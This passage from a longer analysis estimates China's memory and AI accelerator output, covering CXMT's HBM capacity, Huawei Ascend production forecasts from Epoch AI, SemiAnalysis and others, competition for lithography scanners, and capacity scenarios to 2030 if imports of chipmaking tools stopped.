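CXMT has little commercial reason to shift capacity from ordinary DRAM to HBM, because ordinary DRAM gives it more than three times as many bits per wafer and currently earns higher margins. Global Times' *CXMT Corp passes IPO review, plans 2nd-largest fundraising after SMIC* (2026) reports that CXMT's net profit reached 33 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026 on revenue of 50.8 billion yuan. Wang and colleagues found that DDR and LPDDR, the standard types of memory for computers and phones, provided about 99 percent of CXMT's revenue in 2025, and found no HBM project among the planned uses of the share sale proceeds. CXMT's listing announcement gave 27 July 2026 as the first day of trading in Shanghai.

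They therefore assume that the government will press CXMT to make more HBM. This is plausible because state funds hold more than 30 percent of the company and Beijing wants domestic AI chips, but the later figures in their forecast depend partly on this prediction about policy.

The figure for 2026 is also in doubt. In April, DIGITIMES reported that CXMT's HBM3 schedule had slipped and that mass production was unlikely that year. In June, Wang and colleagues wrote that CXMT was still struggling to supply 8-high HBM3 reliably and might skip to the faster HBM3E. Even if CXMT starts 30,000 HBM wafers a month by December, it could still deliver few usable stacks.

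### From HBM wafers to accelerators

The 96GB version of Huawei's Ascend 950DT, the variant of the 950 that uses HBM, shows how many accelerators these wafers could supply. It needs four 24GB stacks, each with eight 24-gigabit dies. At G4's density, an ordinary 24-gigabit die would measure about 100 square millimetres. An HBM die also needs room for TSVs and a very wide interface, so this example assumes 150 square millimetres, which gives about 417 dies per wafer. With Wang and colleagues' yields, 10,000 HBM wafers give:

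| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| DRAM dies printed | 4.2 million |
| Good dies (35%) | 1.46 million |
| Stacks assembled | 182,000 |
| Working stacks (70%) | 128,000 |
| Accelerators supplied | 32,000 |

Each HBM wafer therefore supplies enough memory for about three accelerators. If the memory die measured 120 square millimetres instead, 10,000 wafers would supply enough for about 40,000 accelerators. At 0.14 defects per square centimetre, one logic wafer supplies enough dies for 41 Ascend 950s, so each logic wafer needs about 13 HBM wafers.

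At 30,000 wafers a month, CXMT could supply 1.15 million accelerators a year. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT will reach this rate only at the end of 2026 and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished accelerator. It therefore estimates 2026 output at about a quarter of the full-year figure, or 90,000 wafers, enough for 287,000 accelerators.

Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's HBM and all of the HBM from XMC, a smaller Wuhan chipmaker whose output it models as a tenth of CXMT's. That gives Huawei enough HBM for about 244,000 accelerators before any losses in final packaging, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000. The two results share most of their inputs, so the match mainly shows that the assumed die size is reasonable. If final packaging ruined 20 percent of the accelerators, the total would fall to 195,000.

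In September 2025, SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of the older Ascend 910C chips, which use eight stacks each. If each stack held 16GB, the total would be 32 million gigabytes, similar to the roughly 28 million calculated above.

Ordinary DRAM is much easier to supply. Epoch AI thinks the Ascend 950PR, the other variant of the 950, has 128GB of memory similar to LPDDR. A G4 wafer holds about 970 dies of 2GB each, enough for 12 of these accelerators at an 80 percent yield. Huawei reportedly plans to ship 750,000 of them in 2026, and their memory would take only about 5,000 wafers a month. CXMT has plenty of capacity for that, but the 950PR has less than half the memory bandwidth of the 950DT.

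### The foreign HBM stockpile

Until 2026, Huawei depended mainly on foreign HBM. SemiAnalysis estimates that China acquired 13 million stacks, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung. The United States announced its HBM restrictions on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks between those dates.

At eight stacks each, 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. SemiAnalysis expected China to run out by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's later accounting has the stockpile lasting into 2026:

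| Step | Stacks |
|---|---|
| Total stockpile | 13 million |
| Huawei's assumed share (80%) | 10.4 million |
| Used for about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, including packaging losses | 7.6 million |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 million |

After packaging losses, the remaining stacks could supply 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI adds 150,000 because it thinks smuggled HBM was used in place of some of the stockpile in 2025. It expects Huawei to use all of this memory in 2026. If Huawei's share were 90 percent instead of 80, it would have started 2026 with 4.1 million stacks, almost 50 percent more than estimated.

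Whatever HBM remains has limited use because most of it is HBM2E, an older generation, in 16GB stacks that don't fit the 950DT. Wang and colleagues believe some Chinese companies still obtain newer HBM through third countries, sometimes by removing it from partly assembled products. Nobody has a reliable count of this trade. Epoch AI bases its estimate on unusual revenue at two Samsung distributors and calls it highly speculative.

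### Other memory makers and projections to 2030

Epoch AI expects XMC, JHICC and SwaySure all to have meaningful HBM capacity by 2030. JHICC is a DRAM maker in Fujian province, and SwaySure is linked to Huawei. There is little public evidence of how much HBM any of the three makes today. The figure used for XMC, a tenth of CXMT's output, is a modelling assumption.

Epoch AI extends SemiAnalysis' trend to project that about 32 percent of CXMT's DRAM wafers will go to HBM in 2030. If CXMT's total capacity also tripled, its HBM capacity would grow about tenfold from the end of 2026, to roughly 300,000 wafer starts per month.

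Tripling capacity would require much faster expansion. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to add 70,000 to 85,000 wspm a year through 2028, bringing its capacity to 500,000 wspm. Reaching about 1 million by the end of 2030 would then require adding 275,000 a year. CXMT's planned Shanghai site could eventually hold more than 400,000 wspm, but Wang and colleagues doubt that the company can expand much faster than planned, because fabs take a long time to build.

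Estimates for the whole country are higher. Epoch AI cites an estimate of 1.4 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030 and also tests an optimistic scenario of 2 million, with 30 percent used for HBM. In that scenario, China would make 600,000 HBM wafers a month, 18 times Epoch AI's figure for the end of 2026.

### Competition for immersion scanners

DRAM already takes up more of China's immersion scanners than 7nm-class logic does. CXMT doesn't publish the number of immersion passes per wafer, but 10 to 20 is a plausible range for a memory chip with a regular array and only a few wiring layers. At 250 wafers per hour and 65 percent utilisation, one scanner makes about 119,000 passes a month, enough for 5,900 to 11,900 DRAM wafers:

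| DRAM capacity | Scanners at 10 passes | Scanners at 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| CXMT, end of 2026 (350,000 wspm) | 30 | 59 |
| CXMT, end of 2028 (500,000 wspm) | 42 | 84 |
| All of China, 2030 (1.4 million wspm) | 118 | 236 |

By the same method, SMIC's estimated 7nm-class capacity of 45,000 wafer starts per month would need about 13 scanners. CXMT's expansion in 2026 alone would need 7 to 14. China's 250 to 350 immersion scanners are enough for CXMT's plans through 2028, but making 1.4 million DRAM wafers a month could require between a third and almost all of them. G5 will probably need more scanner passes per wafer than G4, though each G5 wafer also stores more data.

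HBM increases the competition for scanner time because it uses so many wafers. TSVs are too large to need immersion scanners, so an HBM wafer needs about as many immersion passes as any other DRAM wafer. But the memory for one 950DT uses about a third of a wafer, or three to six passes, while its two main logic dies use less than one pass. Improving HBM yields would therefore free more scanner time per accelerator than improving logic yields.

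Export rules currently keep the memory and logic industries partly separate. They largely cut SMIC's advanced fabs off from new ASML immersion scanners, but CXMT is not on the Entity List, and Chinese companies can still import older models under Dutch licence. SMIC's advanced fabs therefore usually could not have directly bought the scanners that go to CXMT, although SemiAnalysis reported in September 2025 that certain SMIC facilities could still receive NXT:1980 scanners. Tom's Hardware expects lithography to limit CXMT's growth, while Wang and colleagues emphasise construction time. The scanner estimates support Wang and colleagues for the next two years, unless CXMT is short of the most accurate models, which SMIC also needs for its hardest layers.

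## How many AI accelerators Huawei and others can make

Huawei makes most of China's AI accelerators but doesn't publish how many. Forecasts of its 2026 output range from under 300,000 to 1.5 million, mainly because of different assumptions about memory. Huawei's past output is a poor guide to what China's existing chipmaking tools can produce, because many of those accelerators contained logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

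### The scarcest part limits output

An accelerator needs logic dies, memory and a place on a packaging line. Production stops when any one of these runs out, so output depends on the smallest of three numbers:

$$\text{accelerators} = Y_p \times \min\left(\frac{L}{l},\ \frac{M}{m},\ P\right)$$

L is the number of good logic dies, and l is the number each accelerator needs. M and m are the equivalent figures for memory. P is the number of packages the packaging lines can assemble, and Yₚ is the share of those packages that work.

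Huawei's three current accelerators need different parts:

| Accelerator | Main logic dies | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | two of about 665 mm² | eight 16GB stacks of HBM |
| Ascend 950PR | two of about 400 mm² | 128GB, probably similar to LPDDR |
| Ascend 950DT | the same two as the 950PR | four stacks of HBM, 96GB or 144GB in total |

Memory limits how many 910Cs Huawei can make. The foreign HBM that Epoch AI thinks Huawei had left at the start of 2026 was enough for 350,000 packages, which need 700,000 logic dies. At 0.14 defects per square centimetre, SMIC could make those dies from about 22,000 wafers, or half a month's output at the 7nm-class capacity that SemiAnalysis forecast for the end of 2025.

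The 950PR doesn't appear to use HBM, and CXMT makes plenty of ordinary DRAM, so logic dies, packaging or the time it takes to increase production must limit how many 950PRs can be made. The 950DT uses the same logic dies but needs HBM3-class memory, which CXMT has only begun to make.

P is the least certain of the three numbers. Epoch AI considers packaging a relative strength of China, where JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have packaged chips for foreign chipmakers for decades. But Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* describes the advanced packaging that Nvidia uses as out of China's reach. The main output estimates account for packaging losses but do not separately limit the number of packages.

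### Epoch AI's model of 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend accelerators in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. It builds the 2026 figure by working out how many accelerators each source of memory could support. The last column below converts the units into H100-equivalents, using each chip's peak speed on paper:

| Accelerator | Source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
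|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

By the same method, Nvidia will make 5.9 million accelerators, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei will therefore make about a quarter as many accelerators as Nvidia, with less than 4 percent of the total computing power of Nvidia's. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei, that percentage rises to only 6.

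The total is more reliable than the breakdown. The row for smuggled memory in 2026 is the least reliable, because Epoch AI converts two distributors' unusual revenue into memory at an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. If the memory cost more, the same revenue would represent fewer chips. The 950PR row repeats a production target that Tom's Hardware attributed to Huawei, so it isn't an independent estimate.

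Epoch AI's total closely matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascend units in 2026. But half of Epoch AI's total comes from Huawei's own target, so the match provides little independent support.

### Output with Chinese memory only

Epoch AI expects Huawei's computing output to stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM. That share would start at about 0.5 percent in 2026, when Huawei would make 240,000 accelerators, and rise as CXMT expands. By 2028 Huawei would make just under 1 million H100-equivalents a year, and Nvidia nearly 100 million.

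That 1 percent covers only part of China's domestic capability because it leaves out the 950PR, whose logic and memory could both come from Chinese fabs. Adding the 750,000 units in Huawei's target brings the 2026 total to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or just over 2 percent of Nvidia's output.

The reasons for the gap change over time. Epoch AI splits it into the amount of usable HBM each company has and the computing power each gets from a gigabyte of it:

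| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Combined advantage | almost 200 times | about 100 times |

More memory alone wouldn't let Huawei match Nvidia's output. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as Chinese makers supply to it in 2028, its output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11 percent of Nvidia's. At $15 per gigabyte, the smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion, which Epoch AI considers implausible.

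By a rougher calculation, Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese DRAM in 2030 would let Huawei make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. That is still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

### Units, dies and H100-equivalents

Two of the best-known figures for 2026 are almost identical but measure different things. The Wall Street Journal's figure is 1.5 million finished accelerators, and Bloomberg's, relayed in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, is up to 1.6 million dies.

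Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, which would use 1.2 million of the 1.6 million dies. The other 400,000 dies could go into 200,000 accelerators with two dies each or 400,000 with one. Bloomberg's figures therefore imply 800,000 to 1 million accelerators, well below the Wall Street Journal's number.

Counts of finished accelerators can also mislead, because Huawei's newer chip, the 950, is slower than the 910C. Epoch AI rates a 910C at about 0.8 of an H100 and either version of the 950 at about 0.5. These ratios are based on peak speed on 8-bit numbers, but Epoch AI compares the 910C with the H100 at 16-bit because the 910C lacks direct support for the 8-bit format.

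Huawei's growth looks slower in computing power than in units. In Epoch AI's model, its output rises by almost 90 percent in units between 2025 and 2026. If the 2025 output had the mix of chips that SemiAnalysis estimated, its computing power equaled that of about 580,000 H100s, and the increase in computing power is only about half.

Estimates in H100-equivalents also depend on the number format used to compare chips. The 950 can perform 2,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, about as many as an H100 can perform on 8-bit numbers. The H100 has no native 4-bit mode, so for software that can use 4-bit numbers, a 950 is equivalent to about one H100. Counting this way would raise Huawei's estimated 2026 output to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, but Nvidia's would rise too because its newer chips support 4-bit numbers.

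These measures leave out memory bandwidth, where Huawei is less far behind. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM, its total bandwidth will be 1.4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2 percent in 2028. Epoch AI also thinks Huawei's less mature software widens the gap in practice, though software is harder to measure.

### The TSMC die stock

SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of US export controls. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million of 7nm wafers through an intermediary, Sophgo. The two figures are compatible. If each wafer cost $10,000, Huawei would have received 50,000 wafers. At half of SMIC's estimated defect density, each wafer would yield about 50 good dies, for a total of 2.5 million.

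The stock held enough dies for every Ascend accelerator that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. SemiAnalysis puts shipments at 507,000 in 2024, mostly the single-die 910B. It forecast 805,000 for 2025, including 653,000 of the two-die 910C. These accelerators contain 2.0 million to 2.2 million dies. If packaging ruined 20 percent of the dies, Huawei would have used 2.5 million to 2.8 million.

SMIC was making Ascend dies over the same period, so Huawei didn't need to use the whole stock. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis expected the stock to last up to nine more months. Nobody outside the two companies knows how many dies in the finished accelerators came from each source, so shipments from those years don't measure what SMIC's scanners could produce.

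SMIC could replace the TSMC dies without using a large part of its capacity, but the foreign HBM is harder to replace. At about 32 good dies per wafer, SMIC would need about 91,000 wafers to match the whole stock of dies. That is 7,600 wafers a month for a year, close to the 7,000 a month that Morgan Stanley expected for 2025.

### Comparing the forecasts

The lowest official estimate came from Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department's under secretary for export controls, who told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. SemiAnalysis rejected that estimate as far too low.

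| Source | Year covered | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler, June 2025 | 2025 | at most 200,000 | Huawei's AI chips |
| Bloomberg, September 2025 | 2025 | about 300,000 | 910C only |
| SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | 2025 | 805,000 | all Ascend accelerators |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 2025 | 800,000 | all Ascend accelerators |
| SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | 2026 | 250,000–300,000 | 910Cs that CXMT's HBM could support |
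| Bloomberg, September 2025 | 2026 | about 600,000 | 910C only |
| Bloomberg, September 2025 | 2026 | up to 1.6 million | dies, including inventory |
| Wall Street Journal | 2026 | 1.5 million | all Ascend accelerators |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 2026 | 1.5 million | all Ascend accelerators |

Bloomberg reported that the 2026 target was roughly double 2025 output, which puts its 2025 figure at about half the target. The 2025 figure is less than half of SemiAnalysis' figure for the 910C. Neither yield nor inventory easily explains this gap, since both figures appear to refer to finished accelerators.

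SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI disagree less about Huawei's output in 2026 than their totals suggest. SemiAnalysis expected output to fall without smuggled HBM, while Epoch AI expects it to almost double. All the growth Epoch AI expects comes from the 950PR, which doesn't need HBM. It expects Huawei to make 750,000 accelerators with HBM in 2026, slightly fewer than Huawei's total for 2025. SemiAnalysis didn't count on a chip like the 950PR because it considered slower memory unsuitable for leading language models and for running models on a large scale.

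### What Huawei delivered

Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in September 2026 that the company had delivered more than 1,000 systems with 384 910C chips each, according to Huxiu's *华为发布Peerium计算架构与灵衢总线，昇腾芯片中国市场占有率超英伟达* (2026). That makes at least 384,000 910Cs, not counting any that Huawei sold in smaller systems. The figure doesn't separate 2025 from 2026, so it can't rule out any of the estimates for 2025.

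Revenue is stronger evidence against the US estimate. Tom's Hardware puts Huawei's 2025 revenue from AI processors at $7.5 billion. If Huawei had sold only 200,000 processors, the average price would have been $37,500, close to the roughly $40,000 that Epoch AI gives for Nvidia's far faster B300. With 805,000 sold, the average would be about $9,300. With Bloomberg's 300,000 910Cs plus the 152,000 910Bs in SemiAnalysis' forecast, it would be about $16,600. Both of the lower prices are plausible, so Huawei could have made anywhere from about 450,000 to 800,000 processors in 2025.

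The evidence suggests that 1.5 million is too high for 2026. Xu said in September that the number of 950PRs on the market was "not large". He added that customers were still testing systems built on the 950DT and that volume supply should begin at the end of the year or early in 2027. A broker's note summarised in CFi.CN's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026) repeated this timing in late November but still gave a target of about 750,000 950PRs for the year.

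The delay matters because Epoch AI's model includes 320,000 950DTs in 2026. The table shows the effect of moving them all to 2027, then of halving the number of 950PRs as well:

| Case for 2026 | Units | H100-equivalents | Share of Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's median | 1.5 million | 880,000 | 3.8% |
| No 950DTs until 2027 | 1.2 million | 720,000 | 3.1% |
| Also half as many 950PRs | 800,000 | 530,000 | 2.3% |

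In the last case, Huawei would make no more accelerators than Epoch AI estimates it made in 2025. This case is deliberately low, since Huawei planned to ship most of its 950PRs in the second half of the year. Some 950DTs may also be packaged in 2026 but not reach customers until 2027.

The source of the 950DT's memory is also unclear. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company yet makes HBM in volume and that Huawei has not named the maker of its own HBM. This counts against Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese HBM would support 240,000 accelerators in 2026.

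### Is memory or logic the bottleneck?

Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis both name high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the bottleneck. SemiAnalysis calculated that Huawei could make 300,000 910Cs in 2026 with CXMT's HBM, and more than 5 million, a theoretical maximum, if it had unlimited HBM. At 32 good dies per wafer and 20 percent packaging losses, making 5 million would take about 33,000 wafers a month. That is more than half of the advanced capacity SemiAnalysis expects SMIC to have in 2026, so SMIC would have to turn away many other customers.

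SemiAnalysis also points out that in trade talks, Chinese officials asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM but didn't ask for lithography tools or more access to TSMC. This suggests that Beijing considered memory the more urgent problem in 2025, though it may also have thought the other requests were hopeless.

*HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises a more recent report from The Information. According to the report, Huawei has told some customers that its next accelerator, the Ascend 960DT, will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. Huawei would have little reason to do this unless it had, or expected to have, more logic dies than memory. A Shenzhen broker said the price of one HBM3E unit in China had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. The report relies heavily on anonymous dealers and gives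 no shipment volumes.

In July 2026 Liang and Li wrote in DIGITIMES that SMIC's limited 7nm-class capacity, for which 15 chipmakers were competing, was a more immediate constraint than chip design. This doesn't conflict with a shortage of HBM, because they were comparing capacity with design ability. Epoch AI assumes that HBM will remain the limit through 2028, and notes that its figures would be upper bounds if logic or packaging ran out first.

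Whether both shortages can exist at once depends on how many wafers SMIC makes and how many its customers want. The table estimates demand at 0.14 defects per square centimetre and at double that density, with 20 percent packaging losses for accelerators. Cambricon's row uses a reported yield of 20 percent in both columns and assumes two large dies per accelerator, which is probably too many for its smaller products:

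| Use | Wafers per month at 0.14 | Wafers per month at 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Epoch AI's 1.5 million accelerators | 5,500 | 12,000 |
| Cambricon, 500,000 accelerators | 6,500 | 6,500 |
| Processors for 58 million phones | 13,000 | 16,000 |
| Total | 25,000 | 34,500 |

If SMIC can make 45,000 wafers a month, it can supply all of them and some smaller designers. If Nikkei's figure of fewer than 20,000 is right, SMIC can't meet even the lower total. HBM supply could then limit production of Huawei's 910C and 950DT, while a shortage of wafers could limit the 950PR and the smaller companies' chips. SMIC would probably serve Huawei first, so the shortage would affect the other designers more.

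Timing also helps reconcile the two views. SMIC's production takes eight months, so companies competing for wafers in July 2026 were trying to secure chips for 2027. Huawei's accelerators for 2026 came mostly from wafers that SMIC had started by April.

The 950PR is the best evidence that memory isn't the only limit. Tom's Hardware reported that even 750,000 units would fall short of demand, and Xu's remarks suggest that Huawei was behind that pace in September. The 950PR doesn't use HBM, so an HBM shortage can't explain the shortfall. N+3 yield, packaging and slow production are all possible causes, but the evidence doesn't show which matters most.

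Xu gave no definite answer when reporters asked which stages limited Ascend production. He said China's bottlenecks were basically the same as the world's and mentioned the high prices that makers of memory and optical modules could charge. He expected global supply to catch up with demand in about 2029 and thought China might take longer.

### Cambricon and the other designers

Cambricon is the largest Chinese competitor for the same parts. It aimed to deliver about 500,000 accelerators in 2026, more than triple its 2025 output, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware. Up to 300,000 would be its most advanced models, the Siyuan 590 and 690, which SMIC makes on its N+2 process. The yield on Cambricon's largest dies was about 20 percent.

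Cambricon's target looks doubtful because of the memory it would require. If each of the 300,000 advanced accelerators in it had 96GB of HBM, like the smaller 950DT, together they would need about 29 million gigabytes. That is slightly more than CXMT's entire estimated HBM output for 2026, most of which Epoch AI expects to go to Huawei. Cambricon could reach its target only by using stockpiled or smuggled HBM, or other kinds of memory.

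Smaller companies add to the demand. Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are increasing production of their own accelerators, according to Epoch AI. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) reports that the Chinese designer MetaX began mass-producing its C600 in May using an entirely domestic process.

Epoch AI assumes Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of the AI computing power that Chinese companies produce. On that basis, if Huawei produces 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, China as a whole would produce about 1.1 million, less than 5 percent of Nvidia's output.

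Huawei's share of China's AI chip market can rise sharply without much growth in its output if Nvidia sells less there. Nvidia's chief executive said in 2026 that the company's share of the Chinese market had dropped to zero. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, expects Huawei and Cambricon to gain share as Nvidia retreats, and Xu believes that Ascend has already overtaken Nvidia in China.

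### Does the faster roadmap change the projections?

Huawei moved up the release of its next accelerator, the Ascend 960, in September 2026. TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025) had listed the 960 for the fourth quarter of 2027 and the 970 for a year later. Huawei now plans two versions of the 960, with the 960DT due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). The 970 is still due in 2028.

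Releasing Ascend chips earlier doesn't give Huawei more parts to build them with. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) notes that Huawei announced the faster schedule while admitting that supply couldn't keep up with demand. The company had recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent and told customers that components were scarce, according to a 2026 Straits Times article, *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*. DeepSeek alone plans to deploy at least 160,000 units of the 950DT, half of what Epoch AI expected Huawei to make in 2026.

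The Ascend 960DT needs much more memory than its predecessor, the 950DT. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) lists 288GB, three times as much as the smaller version of the 950DT, and a bandwidth of 9.6 terabytes per second. Its 8-bit speed is only twice as high, so Huawei would get a third less computing power per gigabyte than with the smaller 950DT, and the same amount as with the larger 144GB version.

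To see the effect on output, suppose CXMT expands its HBM production as Wang and colleagues forecast. After Epoch AI's five-month delay, about 385,000 wafers would be available for accelerators made in 2027. At present estimated yields, with Epoch AI's shares for Huawei and 20 percent packaging losses, Huawei could make any one of these:

| If Huawei made only | Accelerators in 2027 | H100-equivalents |
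|---|---|---|
| 950DT, 96GB | 790,000 | 400,000 |
| 950DT, 144GB | 530,000 | 270,000 |
| 960DT, 288GB | 260,000 | 270,000 |

Higher HBM yields would raise all three rows by the same proportion. Moving to the 960DT gives Huawei faster accelerators but no more total computing power from the same amount of memory. Faster chips are still useful for training large models, because a system with a given amount of computing power needs fewer of them. But each of Huawei's new 4,096-chip systems needs about 1.2 million gigabytes of HBM, so CXMT's estimated 2026 output would be enough for only 23 systems.

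The new schedule has little effect on Epoch AI's projection for 2028, which already assumes that the 960 will be Huawei's main chip that year. In 2027, the loss of the foreign HBM stockpile matters more than the new schedule. The stockpile supports 340,000 of the 880,000 H100-equivalents in the 2026 estimate, and Chinese HBM production would have to grow quickly just to replace it.

Smuggled memory could raise output, but it would be expensive. If the 960DT uses eight 36GB stacks, the memory for one accelerator would cost about $32,000 at the Shenzhen broker's price. By comparison, Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for an entire 950DT.

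The 960PR could make more difference if, like the 950PR, it uses ordinary memory. Huawei could then produce more total computing power without waiting for HBM, and its production would depend more on SMIC's wafer output and yields.

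## How far capacity could grow if tool imports stopped

Suppose foreign companies shipped their last new chipmaking tools to China at the end of 2026 but kept servicing the ones already there. China would still add advanced logic capacity for a while, using tools that had already arrived, tools taken from other production lines, and tools made in China. The growth runway is how long that growth could last.

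In the middle scenario below, 7nm-class capacity rises from 40,000 wafer starts per month at the end of 2026 to 85,000 at the end of 2030, with growth slowing sharply after the first year. With continued imports, it would reach 130,000.

### Tools that have arrived but aren't running

China received roughly 110 immersion scanners in 2025 and 2026, and some are probably not yet in production. Even after a line starts, SMIC takes about six months to process an advanced wafer, so tools that arrived in late 2026 will add little to output before the second half of 2027.

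Other tools are idle because other equipment they need is missing, as SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, acknowledged in early 2026. SMIC's busy mature lines and CXMT's growth show that Chinese buyers use many of the scanners they import for older chips as declared. Ball's statement to Congress that buyers either stockpile these scanners or divert them to advanced lines is therefore too sweeping. Ball gave no figures for how many are stockpiled or diverted.

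Idle tools only add capacity if they form complete lines. According to Zhao, some equipment orders take more than 24 months to arrive, so a fab could have most of a production line when imports stopped but be unable to start it because it was still waiting for its last few inspection machines. The backlog of idle tools could therefore add anywhere from nothing to perhaps two years of normal expansion. Holding these tools is also expensive, since 20 idle scanners tie up $1.1 billion to $1.6 billion at the price implied by Fedasiuk and Torres' valuation.

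### Taking tools from older chips

A chipmaker can also move scanners from mature lines to advanced ones. If scanners limit output on both lines, each additional 7nm-class wafer means about six fewer 28nm wafers.

That trade could lose money. SMIC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $2,200 per 300mm wafer, averaged over all its processes. At that average, six wafers bring in about $13,000, more than the illustrative $10,000 assumed earlier for a 7nm-class wafer. The state could cover the difference but couldn't replace the lost chips, some of which would be the power-management chips and controllers that AI servers need alongside their accelerators.

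The actual loss could be smaller or larger than six to one. A mature line with idle scanners could give up a few without losing output. But a 28nm line doesn't have enough deposition, etching and measurement tools for 7nm-class work, so moving its scanners alone doesn't create an advanced line. A 14nm line is a much better source because it shares many of its tools with a 7nm-class line.

### Upgrades and better yield

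Faster scanners would add little capacity. Raising a scanner's speed from 275 to 330 wafers per hour increases its potential output by 20 percent, but a fab that already has more than enough scanner time gains nothing from this while something else limits its production.

Scanner accuracy could matter more. If half of a wafer's immersion passes need one of SMIC's nine best scanners, each of those machines supports about 7,000 wafer starts per month. Upgrading an NXT:1980Fi to the same standard would raise the limit by that amount, if unofficial engineers can do it with second-hand parts. Nobody has published measurements showing that they can.

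Better yield could add more working chips than any other source of growth, even though it adds no wafers. Goldman Sachs expects SMIC's yield on advanced chips to rise from 23 percent in 2026 to 50 percent in 2030, which would more than double the number of working chips per wafer. The gain would be smaller if SMIC's yield is already higher than Goldman estimates. For example, halving a defect density of 0.14 per square centimetre would raise the yield of a 400-square-millimetre chip from 57 to 76 percent, giving about a third more working chips per wafer.

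Improving yield takes test wafers, engineers' time and inspection capacity. It is also slow, because SMIC takes so long to process wafers that it can fit in only eight successive production runs between 2027 and 2030. SMIC can test many changes in parallel, but it has to wait for earlier results before testing changes that depend on them.

### How much of a production line China can make

Once the backlog ran out, new lines would depend on Chinese toolmakers. Estimates of their current share differ widely. Chinese suppliers won 35 percent of Chinese fabs' equipment purchases in 2025, up from about 10 percent three years earlier, according to figures from China's semiconductor industry association reported by Tom's Hardware. 中财网's *国产DUV光刻机量产突破 28nm设备加速替代* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, cites brokers' research that puts the share at 13.6 percent. Goldman's figure is 26 percent.

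A 13.6 percent share for Chinese suppliers seems too low given their revenues. 中财网 puts the Chinese market in 2025 at $49.3 billion, and 13.6 percent of that is $6.7 billion. It also gives revenue of $5.1 billion for Naura, China's largest toolmaker, and the cleaning specialist ACM Research had another $0.9 billion. Unless much of that came from other products or from abroad, only $0.7 billion would be left for all other Chinese suppliers combined. A 35 percent share may be too high, because it would require $17 billion in sales, almost three times the combined revenue of Naura and ACM Research.

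Chinese suppliers are also weaker in some categories than their average share suggests. They do best in etching and deposition, but they won only 25 percent of spending on metrology and 18 percent on lithography. Most of the Chinese lithography machines were for packaging or old processes. A fab can't make up for a missing inspection tool with an extra etcher, so the scarcest kind of tool limits how fast capacity can grow.

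Chinese toolmakers already have secure demand. Since the end of 2025, Chinese fabs adding capacity have had to buy at least half of the new equipment from domestic suppliers, and Naura has orders stretching into 2027. But with full order books, these toolmakers couldn't quickly replace foreign suppliers. In March 2026, a group of industry leaders, including a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of Naura and the memory maker YMTC, described China's tool industry as "small, fragmented, and weak".

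### Three scenarios to 2030

A simple model combines these sources of growth. It assumes that advanced capacity expands at its normal pace while delivered tools last, then at the slower pace that Chinese tools can sustain:

$$C_{2030} = C_{2026} + E\,\bigl(b + (4-b)\,s\bigr) + \frac{M}{6}$$

C is advanced capacity in wafer starts per month (wspm), and E is the capacity normally added each year with imports. The backlog of delivered tools can support b years of expansion, after which Chinese tools can sustain a share s of the normal pace. M is the mature capacity that chipmakers give up to make advanced chips, losing six older wafers for each advanced one.

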